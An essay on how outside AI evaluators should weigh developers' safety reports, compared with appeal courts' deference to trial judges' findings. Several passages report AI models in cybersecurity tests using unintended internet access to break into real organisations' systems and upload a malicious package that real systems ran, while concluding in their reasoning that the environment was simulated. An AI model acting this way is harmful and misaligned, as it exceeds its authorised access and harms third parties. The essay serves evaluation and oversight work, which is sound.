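# How external evaluators should weigh AI developers' reports against their own tests

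## What does an outside evaluator see for itself, and what is it told?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test their own systems and publish reports on what they find. External evaluators are people or organizations outside the developer who also test and review these systems, or judge the developer's claims about them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois now requires large developers to hire a third party for a yearly audit, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models.

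An evaluator gathers some evidence itself, by running the model or watching it run. The rest comes from the developer, through interviews, written summaries, records of past runs or a published risk report. The evaluator is usually not present during training, the company's own use of the model or an accident, so it has to rely on what the developer provides about them.

### Who the evaluators are

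*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the most advanced models from outside. Many work for specialist organisations, mostly nonprofits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies how much models can do on their own, Apollo Research looks for deception, and SecureBio tests whether models can help with biological weapons. Governments also have their own institutes. The largest is the UK AI Security Institute, with over 100 technical staff, and its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commercial firms include Irregular, which builds cybersecurity tests, and Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture.

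Outside evaluators differ in who pays them. METR takes no compensation for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, though companies give it access and free use of their models. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, whatever they find, and some decline. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued against that kind of tie in an open letter. Unpaid evaluators also face pressure, since they need the developer's goodwill to see the next model.

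Some evaluators take part in a test without running the model, so they get even the results from somebody else. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) classified the role of every institute in three joint tests by an international network of government institutes. They found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but no document shows them running a model.

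### How an engagement runs

Most engagements are voluntary, so the developer has to agree to them. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the assessor usually signs a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI then provides an early checkpoint (a version of the model saved before release) and selected results from its own tests. For biology and cybersecurity, it also provides versions with fewer safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Some assessors can also read the model's written reasoning.

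The evaluator usually runs its tests through an API, a programming interface that takes inputs and returns the model's outputs. The model runs within a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. In some engagements, the evaluator mostly reads documents and asks questions. When METR reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had written in 2025, the non-public evidence consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees.

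The developer reviews the draft before publication. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the contract clause it has published requires written approval, names no grounds for refusal, and treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Anthropic has since given METR better terms, with no veto over findings on risk and only narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. The finished report often appears alongside a shorter account in the system card, the document a company issues with a new model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state which claim they tested, on exactly which system, with what harness and budget, and how they checked that the result was valid. Brundage and colleagues found, however, that system cards often leave out the methods and sometimes even the evaluators' names.

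### One claim, seen from six distances

A developer might claim that the model did not reach the internet during a test. Evidence for this can take six forms, ranging from the developer's unsupported statement to the evaluator watching the test as it happens.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests in July 2026. In these tests, a model has to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misconfiguration in the environment of Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner. Neither company knew. In six runs, the model used the internet to break into real systems belonging to three organisations.

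A developer might tell an evaluator that "the model had no internet access." In the spring of 2026 Anthropic could have said this in good faith and been wrong. Such a statement commits the company to a position it can be held to, especially if it is an attestation (a formal declaration that something is true), but the evaluator still has to take the fact itself on trust. The statement is also meant as a claim about what happened in the test, when it actually describes how someone intended to set the test up. Spoken statements can be hard to use. Apollo's 2026 agreement with OpenAI, quoted by the commentator thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lets Apollo publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

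A summary shows some of the work behind a claim. An evaluator who reads "We searched 141,006 runs and found three incidents" learns that somebody looked, and how widely. The evaluator can then ask how the developer chose the runs, what the search would have caught, and whether a person or an AI model read them. It can also notice when the summary addresses a slightly different question. For example, Anthropic's post counts break-ins but gives no figure for runs in which a model reached the internet and did no harm. Those runs would also make the claim false.

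A transcript is the log of a single run, with the model's messages, its actions and the results that came back. If the developer shares only extracts, such as a handful of transcripts it picked, one transcript with a real outside connection is enough to refute the claim, but clean ones barely support it, even if the developer picks them fairly. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a random draw of 1,000 transcripts would have had roughly a 4% chance of including any of the six. An evaluator would have needed about 55,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of catching at least one.

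For a test that is already over, full logs come closest to showing whether it reached outside systems. With every transcript and a log of every network connection the machines made, an evaluator could check each run for outside addresses. It would still have to trust that the logs were complete and unaltered, and that they covered every route out. Somebody also has to read them. The earliest break-ins dated from April. Anthropic began its review on July 23 and had found all three incidents by the next day, so the evidence had been in its own records for up to three months.

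Evaluators who read transcripts can also be misled by the model's reasoning. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. The model had by then concluded in its written reasoning that everything around it was a simulation, partly because the system date was in 2026. An evaluator who relied on that reasoning for the facts would have wrongly concluded that the internet in the transcript was fake.

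In a direct test, an experiment that the evaluator designs and runs itself, it can put the same model in a sealed environment, record all the traffic and see whether the model looks for a way out. This shows what the model does in that environment, but not what a different machine allowed in April. If the developer lends out the original environment, the evaluator can try to open a connection from inside, which is a good check on the configuration as it stands that day.

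Those who run a test may still not know its conditions. In Anthropic's test, the open connection was in an outside partner's environment. Outside traffic was a sign that this test was broken, but it can also be part of a test's design. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet, but the testers had given it access on purpose.

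An evaluator that watches live operation can see a connection open, ask an engineer what the address is, and get the run stopped. Anthropic lists real-time monitoring among the measures that would have revealed the problem sooner. The evaluator still has to take some things on trust, mostly what happens in the runs it doesn't watch, because nobody can watch 141,006 runs and the developer's own monitoring tools have to cover the rest. Evaluators that work on site may also arrive after the event. METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They could not query the model involved or access the infrastructure data directly, as Charnock and colleagues note, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

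### What developers want outsiders for

How much of this evidence an evaluator needs depends on the job. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes three functions of outside assessment.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. The evaluator may re-run the key tests (replication), ask whether the tests measure what they are supposed to (methodology review), or follow the reasoning from the results to the conclusion that the model is safe (holistic review). All three methods rely on the developer's evidence. Replication relies on it least, because the evaluator sees the new results itself, but it still needs a near-identical model and the original prompts and scoring rules. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that methodology review can't catch errors that only emerge when a test runs, and that documents show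 intended designs rather than actual operation. For the internet claim, a reviewer working from documents would have read a plan for a sealed environment and very likely found nothing wrong with it.

Robustness means testing the same safety claim by different methods that the evaluator chooses, including deliberate attempts to get round the safeguards. This function depends least on the developer's evidence, because an evaluator who breaks a safeguard doesn't need the company to confirm that it broke. But the company still supplies the model, and the evaluator relies on the company to say which version it is and how it compares with the one the public will get.

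In supplementation, the evaluator contributes expertise or labor to the developer's own assessment. It may see a great deal first-hand, but it works toward the developer's goals, and its results become part of the developer's evidence. Irregular's work was partly of this kind, since Anthropic says outside partners supply more varied test environments than it could build alone.

Outside evaluators sometimes rely on a developer's evidence for practical reasons as well as because of secrecy. Before releasing the open model gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible through further training, to see what a malicious user might achieve. It asked outsiders to review the method and results rather than repeat the work because, it said, few organisations beyond the large laboratories have the infrastructure or expertise. The reviewers recommended changes, and OpenAI adopted some of them.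 That seems a reasonable division of labour, but the reviewers were still assessing training runs that OpenAI had done itself.

The Forum describes what its members do or have considered and doesn't set a standard. It suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from dangerous thresholds, but the judgement that a model is far from a threshold will often be the developer's own.

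### How much access evaluators had in 2025 and 2026

Most outside evaluators see little for themselves. Brundage and colleagues report that at the end of 2025, most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user, and only a select few got earlier or deeper access. Testing rarely lasted more than a few weeks and often lasted only days. Evaluators almost never saw training data, the model's internal workings or even basic documentation of how the company had trained it. Some providers switched to weaker models without notice when their servers were busy, so evaluators couldn't always be sure which model they had tested.

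Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluation organisations, which have an interest in getting more access. The contributors drew on their own experience where published sources were lacking. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) also describe limited access, limited information and little time, but the two papers share authors, so they are only partly independent. OpenAI reports somewhat better conditions, saying that METR and Apollo have been able to read its models' reasoning since GPT-5.

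In 2026 a few evaluators gained much more access through embedded assessments, in which outsiders can use internal systems and documents and talk to staff much as an employee could. One METR employee spent three weeks in March attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by October six METR staff had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but still could not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November, but thezvi judges that these agreements fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had pledged.

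These are exceptions. As late as September 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that most outside evaluations had tested checkpoints through an API, with no view of live internal systems. In terms of the internet example, most evaluators had their own runs of some version of the model, plus the developer's statements and summaries, and only a few had full logs and live observation.

### Honest, competent, and in a position to see

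The common complaint that AI developers are marking their own homework combines three questions: whether the developer is honest, whether it is competent, and whether it was able to observe what it reports on. Brundage and colleagues separate the first two when they distinguish a developer's incentives from the limits of its understanding, and deception from error. The third is a separate question because even an honest and competent developer may not have been able to observe what happened. For example, OpenAI arranges not to retain the data from some outside tests, so it has little to report about those runs.

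The evidence about Anthropic differs from question to question. On honesty it is fairly good, because the company published a damaging finding when the two victims it had managed to reach had noticed nothing. However, OpenAI had already disclosed an incident of its own, which may have made silence riskier. On competence the evidence is mixed, since Anthropic checked the test environment poorly but then searched quickly and effectively. On opportunity, Anthropic held the transcripts from the start, though the faulty configuration was in a partner's environment. An evaluator who had asked in May only whether Anthropic was trustworthy would have been reassured, and would also have accepted a false belief about the internet.

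Boeing is close to the reverse case. Brundage and colleagues write that before the two crashes of the 737 MAX, which killed 346 people, the US aviation regulator let the company certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft and were best placed to examine it. But in internal surveys, 39% of the employees meant to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. More skill or better instruments would not have done much to relieve that pressure or fear.

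So a remedy for one failing may do nothing for another. Penalties for false statements encourage honesty but don't correct sincere mistakes, while a methodology review checks competence. To learn about opportunity, an evaluator has to ask what the developer was recording at the time, who looked at the records, and when. These questions take little effort to answer, and a developer has little reason to refuse them. Honesty is probably the hardest of the three to check from outside since, as Brundage and colleagues concede, financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud.

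The same questions apply to the evaluator. It may be independent, and better than the developer at a particular kind of test, but have had only two weeks of API access to a model the developer had observed for months.

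## Why do appeal courts defer to the judge who heard the evidence?

Appeal courts also review the conclusions of someone who had a closer view of the evidence. In countries with an English legal tradition, a trial judge, sometimes with a jury, hears the witnesses, looks at the exhibits and decides what happened. If the losing side appeals, a panel of more senior judges reviews the decision, usually working from the exhibits and a written transcript rather than hearing the witnesses again.

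On a question of law, such as what a statute means, the panel gives no weight to the trial judge's answer. Lawyers call this de novo review. On a question of fact, the panel normally defers, meaning it accepts the trial judge's finding even if it might have reached a different one from the same evidence. The best-known reason is that the trial judge saw the witnesses and the panel didn't. Judges have given other reasons, which matter more now that appeal courts can often watch the same video as the trial judge.

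### A hiring dispute in North Carolina

The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City, North Carolina* (1985). In 1975 Bessemer City wanted someone to run its recreation programme. Phyllis Anderson, a 39-year-old schoolteacher, was the only woman among eight applicants. The four men on the hiring committee voted for Donald Kincaid, a 24-year-old who had just graduated in physical education, and the only woman on it, Auddie Boone, voted for Anderson. Anderson sued the city for sex discrimination.

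The trial judge heard Anderson, Kincaid and all five committee members over two days, and decided for Anderson. The judge found that she was better qualified, because the job covered much more than sport and she had the broader experience. The judge also found that the men on the committee were biased. One had testified that a woman would find the job "real hard", and another had encouraged only men to apply. The judge found too that the committee had seriously questioned only Anderson about whether her spouse approved. The judge didn't believe that Kincaid's degree explained the choice, since the committee had first favoured another man without such a degree.

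The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the region, read the same record and reversed the decision. It thought the job was mainly about athletics, which made Kincaid the better candidate. Boone had also testified that she remarked to Kincaid that his new bride wouldn't mind, and the court took this as proof that Anderson wasn't the only applicant to face the question.

The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the trial judge, applying the test from United States v. United States Gypsum Co. (1948). Under that test, a finding of fact is clearly erroneous, even if some evidence supports it, when the reviewing court has looked at all the evidence and has "the definite and firm conviction that a mistake has been committed". An appeal court can't overturn a finding merely because it would have weighed the evidence differently. So where the evidence permits two views, the trial judge's choice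 between them can't be clear error. The justices thought the dispute over qualifications was such a case, and that they would have upheld a trial judge who took either view.

Two trial judges could therefore make opposite findings on identical evidence, and an appeal court would have to uphold both. A finding that survives clear-error review is one that a reasonable judge could make, but it may still be wrong. The justices acknowledged this when they wrote that they didn't claim to know better than the Fourth Circuit what had happened in Bessemer City ten years earlier. Justice Powell wrote separately that one could easily agree with the Fourth Circuit that the trial judge had made a mistake.

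The trial judge had taken Boone's remark about the bride as a joke, made because she was annoyed that only Anderson had been asked the question. The justices couldn't tell from the transcript whether that was right. But they could imagine that Boone's tone had made it obvious to anyone in the room, so they accepted the judge's interpretation.

The justices also said that a trial judge can't protect a finding from review just by calling it a matter of credibility. If documents contradict the witness, or the story makes no sense on its face, an appeal court may well find clear error. Reversal becomes almost impossible only when the witnesses all told coherent and plausible stories and no outside evidence contradicts the one the judge believed.

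The most contested part of the opinion concerns documentary evidence. Some appeal courts had held that they could review findings afresh (de novo) when no witness's credibility was at stake, because they could read a document as well as the trial judge could. The majority rejected that approach. Justice Blackmun agreed with the result but didn't join the opinion, because he had once joined an opinion that generally went the other way and wanted to leave the question for a case that required an answer. In the same year, an amendment to the federal rules settled the point for civil trials without a jury by stating that the clear-error test applies to findings from both oral and documentary evidence.

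### The other reasons for deference

The U.S. Supreme Court gave three reasons for deference besides the trial judge's chance to see the witnesses. Without those reasons, Blackmun's hesitation would be hard to answer. First, trial judges spend their working lives finding facts and get better at it. Second, repeating their work would use a great deal of the courts' resources and add very little accuracy. Third, the parties have already put their effort into persuading one judge and shouldn't have to persuade three more.

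The first argument is about who is more likely to be right. The last is about fairness to the parties, and would hold even if appeal judges were slightly better at finding facts. The argument from cost depends on how much accuracy a second look would add, and the justices offered no evidence that it would add little. Jurtas (2006), in *The Narrowing Scope of Appellate Review*, points out that there is little hard evidence about what would happen with unrestricted appeals or with no appeals at all. Most people assume that both would work badly.

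In *Housen v Nikolaisen* (2002), the Supreme Court of Canada went further in separating deference from the trial judge's chance to see the witnesses. A passenger was injured in a car accident on a rural road, and the trial judge held the municipality partly to blame for failing to post warning signs. The provincial appeal court overturned the finding of negligence, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision.

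Sexton (2002), in *Bay Ocean Management Inc. v. Gravel and Lake Services Limited*, quotes the central passage. The majority accepted that a trial judge is in a privileged position to assess witnesses, but disagreed with a colleague who saw this as the main reason for deference. They said that trial judges also have more practice in weighing evidence and know the whole case, often a vast amount of material, in a way that an appeal judge can't easily match. They added that limiting the cost, number and length of appeals would justify deference even without these advantages. They therefore applied one standard to every factual conclusion, including inferences from undisputed facts. An appeal court may interfere only if it finds a "palpable and overriding error", meaning one that is obvious and played a significant part in the decision.

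Bay Ocean shows how much work this standard saves. A tugboat ran aground while helping a ship to manoeuvre in a river, and the trial judge divided the blame 75% to 25%. The ship's owners brought what Sexton calls very lengthy arguments, nearly all about the facts. The appeal court heard and dismissed them on the same day, apart from a reduction in damages that the other side had conceded.

Appeal courts also defer to maintain confidence in the courts. Rowe, a judge, explains in *The Appellate Function and Standards of Review*, written with Topan and colleagues, that the system presumes trial judges to be competent and that frequent appeals would undermine this presumption. The majority in Housen denied that appeal judges are smarter than trial judges. An appeal judge's job is to check the reasoning for serious errors rather than to write a better judgment.

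Jurtas argues that all this is a compromise between conflicting aims, such as correcting mistakes and finishing cases at a reasonable cost. No principle determines where to strike it. In his own household there are no appeals. Whichever parent answers a daughter's request first, the other upholds the answer. This saves effort, but sometimes one parent has to defend a terrible decision, and he suspects that his daughters choose carefully whom to ask. He also argues that the amount of review should depend on the quality of the first hearing, so a quick, summary decision needs a more thorough review than one reached after an elaborate trial.

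In a footnote he disputes the idea that the trial judge always has the better view of the facts. A trial judge hears the evidence once, in the order the lawyers present it. An appeal judge with a full transcript can compare what one witness said on the first day with what another said on the fourth. In some cases this may catch mistakes that the trial judge was bound to miss. The objection is a good one, but it depends on appeal judges reading the whole transcript, which they often don't do.

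### Skid marks in New South Wales

Australian courts defer too, but their highest court has been more willing to say when deference must stop. *Fox v Percy* (Gleeson, Gummow and Kirby, 2003) concerned a 1992 collision between a horse and a Volkswagen van on a country road about seven metres wide. The rider, Barbara Fox, and the driver, Megan Percy, each swore that she had been on her correct side. A police constable's sketch from the scene showed ten metres of skid marks directly behind the van, all on Percy's correct side.

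The trial took place seven years later and lasted four days. The judge accepted that the skid marks were where the constable had drawn them. But he found that Percy had been on the wrong side, because he believed Fox and her friend, who had been riding behind her. He also relied on a traffic engineer whose first report didn't mention the skid marks. The appeal court reversed him by two votes to one, and the High Court of Australia agreed.

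Fox's lawyers suggested that Percy had hit the horse on the wrong side of the road and then steered back. Gleeson and colleagues reasoned that this would have left marks at an angle, but the marks were almost straight. No impression of Fox's honesty could change this. An appeal court must allow for what the trial judge saw but must also conduct a real review. It should overturn a finding when "incontrovertible facts or uncontested testimony" show that the finding is wrong. In rarer cases, it may overturn one that is "glaringly improbable" or contrary to compelling inferences, even if the trial judge says that the finding rests on credibility.

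The result would probably have been the same in the United States, where documents that contradict a witness can also justify reversal. The two countries differ on inferences from undisputed facts. Under an older Australian rule that the judges repeated, an appeal court is generally in as good a position as the trial judge to draw them. It gives the trial judge's view some weight and then follows its own. The evidence about Phyllis Anderson's and Donald Kincaid's backgrounds was essentially undisputed, so an Australian court could probably have done what the Fourth Circuit did and decided for itself who was better qualified.

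Later Australian decisions have moved a little further in this direction. *Who was the driver?* (D'Alessandri, 2019) reports that in Lee v Lee (2019), a dispute over who had been driving a car, the High Court held that appeal courts must show restraint only towards findings likely to have been affected by the judge's impressions of the witnesses. Bar News' *The problem with fact finding* describes this as somewhat narrower than the court's previous statement of the rule. In Cheung, an appeal court threw out findings because the trial judge had believed a witness without dealing with the visa applications, business website and other records that suggested otherwise. Lawyers Weekly's *When should an appellate court disbelieve witnesses it never saw* reports that the appeal court called this a misuse of the trial judge's advantage.

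Australian appeal courts tie deference fairly closely to the trial judge having seen the witnesses, and Canadian courts don't. If seeing witnesses turns out to help judges little, Australian appeal courts would have much less reason to defer, while the Canadian rule would hardly change.

### When both courts can watch the video

Video recordings offer a way to test how much depends on the trial judge's view. A recording may show the disputed event itself, such as a car chase or a police interview, or a witness testifying about the event. In either case, an appeal court can see and hear what the trial court saw and heard on the same recording.

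In State v. Binette (2000), Tennessee's Supreme Court reviewed a trial judge's finding based on a videotape. A police officer had filmed Guy Binette's car while following it and describing what he saw, and had then stopped him. The trial judge watched the tape and found "fairly significant weaving", enough to justify the stop. The Supreme Court's majority held that when a finding doesn't involve credibility, an appeal court should review it de novo, without deferring to the trial judge. The majority watched the tape and saw no pronounced weaving.

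Holder (2000), dissenting in *State of Tennessee v. Guy Binette*, thought credibility was very much at stake. The trial judge had the images, the officer's commentary and the defendant's explanation to compare. On the tape the officer says the car has just made a hard swerve, and the camera barely caught it. He also says the car crossed the yellow line twice and was doing about 60 mph in a 45 mph zone. Someone who watches only the images can easily miss what a person at the scene could see.

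She also objected that three courts had watched the same tape and reached three different interpretations. The majority's became the correct one, she said, only because no further court would look at the tape, which she called a "last in line is right" rule.

But having more judges watch a video might be an improvement, and Holder recognised this argument. Suppose that each judge has a 60% chance of reading a recording correctly, and that they judge independently. A majority of three will then be right about 65% of the time, and a majority of five about 68%. However, if practice has made the trial judge right 70% of the time, that judge alone will be right more often than the majority of five. Holder's answer was that trial judges are the experts. She may be right, but neither she nor the Anderson opinion measures how large their advantage is. The gain from adding judges is also uncertain,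 because judges on a panel read the same arguments and talk to each other, so they will tend to make the same mistakes.

Indiana chose a middle course. The Indiana Office of Court Services' *Love v. State* (2017) describes how Royce Love fled in a van from police until they stopped him in an alley in South Bend. Several officers testified that they used a taser and a dog because he then refused to obey them. Love said he had lain down with his hands up. A police camera recorded the scene. The jury convicted him, but two of three appeal judges reversed the convictions because they thought the video unambiguously showed him cooperating almost at once.

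The Indiana Supreme Court restored two convictions that depended on what happened in the alley, one for resisting the police and one for battery of a police dog. Under its rule, appeal courts defer to findings based on video as they do to findings based on other evidence, unless the video "indisputably contradicts" the finding, meaning that no reasonable person could watch it and agree with the finding. The five justices found the recording dark and hard to make out, so they deferred to the jury.

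Two experienced judges had applied almost the same wording to the same footage and reached the opposite result, even though the rule sounds precise. The U.S. Supreme Court had a similar disagreement in Scott v. Harris (2007), about a police chase that left the fleeing driver paralysed. The Court had to decide whether a reasonable jury could believe the driver's account, a question that an appeal court decides for itself. The majority thought the video plainly contradicted him. Justice Stevens, in dissent, wrote that eight "jurors" on the Court had reached a verdict different from that of the judges in both lower courts. Viewers can disagree about whether a video is indisputable, and a court that is confident about what it sees may not notice that it is interpreting the footage.

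In State v. Diaz-Bridges (2012), three of the five New Jersey justices taking part held that an appeal court gains little or nothing by deferring to a trial judge whose findings come only from a recorded police interrogation. Five years later, in State v. S.S., the same court rejected de novo review, in which the appeal court decides the facts afresh, and returned to deference. *Same As It Ever Was* (Magnuson and Thumma, 2024) sets out the court's reasons. The court reasoned that trial judges have continuing experience in finding facts, and that de novo review would let the highest court's findings prevail because they come last, even if they were no better. De novo review would also weaken the standing of trial courts with the people who appear before them. The court added that deference ends when the record lacks enough credible evidence for a finding.

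None of these reasons is that the trial judge saw more of the interrogation than the appeal judges did. By 2017 the New Jersey court was defending deference on grounds of experience and the division of work.

### Should recordings change the standard?

Eric Magnuson, a former chief justice of Minnesota, and Samuel Thumma, an Arizona appeal judge who used to conduct trials, argue that the format of the evidence should make no difference to how closely an appeal court reviews it. Several of their thirteen reasons concern what would happen if it did. If a lawyer played a video of a witness's earlier testimony, the appeal court would review the resulting findings afresh, but if the lawyer read out the transcript, it would defer to them. Lawyers would then choose the format that suited them on appeal. Most trials also mix live witnesses with recordings, so an appeal court would have to work out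 which parts of a finding came from each.

The last point is the hardest to answer. When a judge believes a witness partly because a video supports her, the finding rests on both, and an appeal court can't review the video's part separately. The points about format are weaker than they look. They show only that courts should treat a video and a transcript of the same words alike, which courts could do by deferring on both or by reviewing both de novo whenever no live witness is involved. The majority in Binette took roughly the second approach, since its rule covers any evidence that raises no question of credibility.

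To choose between these, Magnuson and Thumma rely on the reasons in Anderson and those of the drafters of the 1985 federal rule. The drafters considered the argument that appeal judges can read a document as well as anyone, but decided that stability and economy outweighed it and that the trial court should find the facts. They also worried that reopening factual questions would encourage more appeals. These are serious reasons for limiting appeals of every kind, but they don't show whether the trial judge is any better than appeal judges at interpreting a recording.

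The case for closer review is simplest when a single short recording decides the matter. Rewatching a ten-minute video takes little time, so the objection that closer review uses too many resources almost disappears. An appeal court can also replay the video, pause it and compare it with the transcript, much as Jurtas describes. If the trial judge has misread it, deference preserves an error that three appeal judges could have corrected in an afternoon. The majority in Diaz-Bridges said that appeal courts would not ignore evidence they could observe for themselves.

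Indiana's exception seems sensible for clear recordings, although the disagreement in Love shows that it won't settle many hard cases. It resembles what the Australian judges did with the skid marks. Under both approaches, appeal judges defer unless a physical record fits only one account. Love's video was too dark to show whether he had obeyed the officers, so their testimony still mattered, and the jurors had heard it in person.

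### Can anyone tell honesty from demeanour?

Some judges have long doubted that they can reliably spot a liar by watching. If they can't, seeing the witness is less of an advantage. Gleeson and colleagues quote an English judge who said in 1924 that an ounce of comparison with known facts is worth pounds of demeanour. They also cite scientific studies suggesting that judges, like everybody else, may be poor at detecting lies by how a witness looks. They conclude that judges should reason as far as possible from records made at the time, established facts and the apparent logic of events. The legal journal Hearsay adds that a witness may be dishonest about only part of the evidence, so judging the person as a whole can mislead.

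The best-known summary of the experiments is *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), a meta-analysis by the American psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo. It combined the results of studies reported in 206 documents, covering 24,483 people who tried to distinguish lies from truths in real time, without special aids or training. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

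Observers called 47% of the liars dishonest, but also 39% of the people who were telling the truth. They were therefore only about 1.2 times as likely to call someone dishonest when the person was lying as when the person was telling the truth. Observers did better when they could hear the speaker than when they could only see them. Professionals whose work involves judging honesty did no better than anyone else, which casts doubt on the claim that trial judges become good at this with practice.

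Critics replied that many of the lies in such experiments were trivial, since a student who lies about liking a film has little to fear. Maureen O'Sullivan and colleagues (2009) compared results for groups of police officers in several countries in *Police Lie Detection Accuracy*, and found that officers were more accurate when the liars had something substantial to gain or lose. Witnesses in court often have that much at stake, so the 54% figure may be too low for trials.

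Another reply is that questioning can help expose lies. In experiments that Timothy Levine and colleagues published in 2014, people played a quiz game in which they could cheat, and experienced interviewers then questioned them freely about it. The interviewers judged nearly everyone correctly, and students who later watched recordings of the interviews also did far better than the usual 54%. The improvement seems to have come from what people said in response to good questions, and a recording or careful transcript preserves much of that.

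Neither reply fully defends the traditional argument. A trial judge sees a witness for longer than most experimental subjects do, hears the cross-examination and can compare the answers with other evidence, so the judge may well be more accurate than a stranger watching a short clip. But an appeal court can follow most of the cross-examination and comparison in the record. The experiments give little support for relying on what only someone in the room can observe, such as a witness's nervousness or steady gaze.

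The same research weakens the common argument that appeal judges should defer less when a video of the trial lets them see the witness's face. If a witness's face is a poor guide to honesty, the video adds little to the transcript, for them or for the trial judge. This doesn't apply to a video of the disputed event, because its value doesn't depend on judging anyone's character.

### What remains without demeanour

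Part of the first reason still holds. When the judge in Anderson decided that Boone's remark was a joke, the question was what she had meant, not whether she was lying. Tone of voice often reveals whether a speaker is joking or hesitating, which the deception experiments don't test. A transcript loses that tone, but in such cases a sound recording would give an appeal court most of what the trial judge had.

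Trial judges' skill in finding facts may also still be a reason to defer to them, but that skill has to be something other than spotting liars. Somebody who has conducted hundreds of trials could plausibly be better at recognising which details matter or noticing what is missing from a story. The judges who cite this skill have mostly just asserted that it exists, and comparing the accuracy of trial and appeal judges would be hard because the true facts of a case are rarely known afterwards.

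Of the reasons for deference that bear on truth, the judge's familiarity with all the evidence holds up best. A judge who has spent weeks on a complicated case will know things that a panel reading selected pages won't, quite apart from anything learned by watching the witnesses' faces. This advantage is largest when the record is long and the review is short, and it shrinks to almost nothing when the only evidence is one brief video. Even a judge who knows the evidence well can ignore a plain fact, as the judge in Fox v Percy did with the skid marks after hearing four days of evidence.

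Doubts about demeanour don't weaken the arguments from cost, finality and confidence in the courts. Those arguments explain why a legal system should let most findings stand, since people need to know when a dispute is over. But they would apply almost as well to a finding the trial judge had reached by tossing a coin, so they give an outsider no reason to believe the finding. An outsider who wants to know what happened can take from these cases only the arguments from skill, familiarity and what was audible in the room, and has to ask how far each applies to the case at hand.

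## Is a developer's report more like a judge's finding or a witness's statement?

An AI developer has usually seen far more of its own model than the external evaluator who reads its report. That alone doesn't show that the evaluator should defer to the report, because trial judges and witnesses have both seen more than the people who later review what they say. Appeals courts generally accept a trial judge's factual findings unless they are plainly wrong, but courts question witnesses and compare their answers with other evidence.

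### Do the reasons for deference hold for a developer?

Appeal courts defer to trial judges partly because the judges observed the trial. A developer's staff also have first-hand knowledge, because they trained the model, used it for months and dealt with its accidents. But a judge sits through the whole trial, whereas a company can hold records that none of its staff has read. Anthropic had the transcripts of its models' break-ins for up to three months before anyone searched them. First-hand observation is therefore a reason to defer to a developer only about what somebody at the company watched or read.

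Within that limit, developers are worth listening to because they know the evidence well. Their staff know how the model changed between checkpoints, which odd results came from a broken test harness, and which alarming behaviour had an ordinary explanation. An outsider can't learn all that in a few weeks of API access.

Skill counts for less. Developers are often better than anyone else at eliciting a model's capabilities, but courts credit trial judges with a different skill, choosing between competing accounts. Judges practise it on cases in which they have nothing to gain, and building models doesn't provide that practice. An organisation like METR, which has examined models from more than one company, may have had more of it.

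Cost is a weaker reason to defer to a developer's report than to a judge's finding. In Anderson, the North Carolina hiring case, the U.S. Supreme Court said a second look would add little accuracy, but it was comparing one neutral judge with three others who would read the same record. A second look at the work of somebody with a stake in the answer will probably find more. No evaluator can repeat a large training run, but there are cheaper options, such as checking a sample.

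Fairness to the parties hardly applies, because a developer's internal assessment has no opposing party, and the people a model might harm never had a chance to be heard. Nor does anyone need to settle the question permanently. A company has to decide whether to release a model, but an evaluator can revise its estimate afterwards.

A judge couldn't hear a case if they had the kind of stake in its outcome that a developer has in its own test results. US law disqualifies a federal judge who owns even one share in a company that is a party to the case. A developer owns the product it is assessing, and many of its employees hold shares in the company.

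A developer's report is most like a judge's finding when the developer has seen far more of the model's behavior than the evaluator has. Suppose an evaluator runs 200 tests and twice sees the model delete a log file. The developer has examined 50,000 sessions of internal use and reports that this happens only when one faulty tool returns an error. An evaluator who preferred its own interpretation just because it was independent would probably be wrong, and it lacks the resources to examine that many sessions. The developer also has some reason to want the truth, since its own staff work with the model every day.

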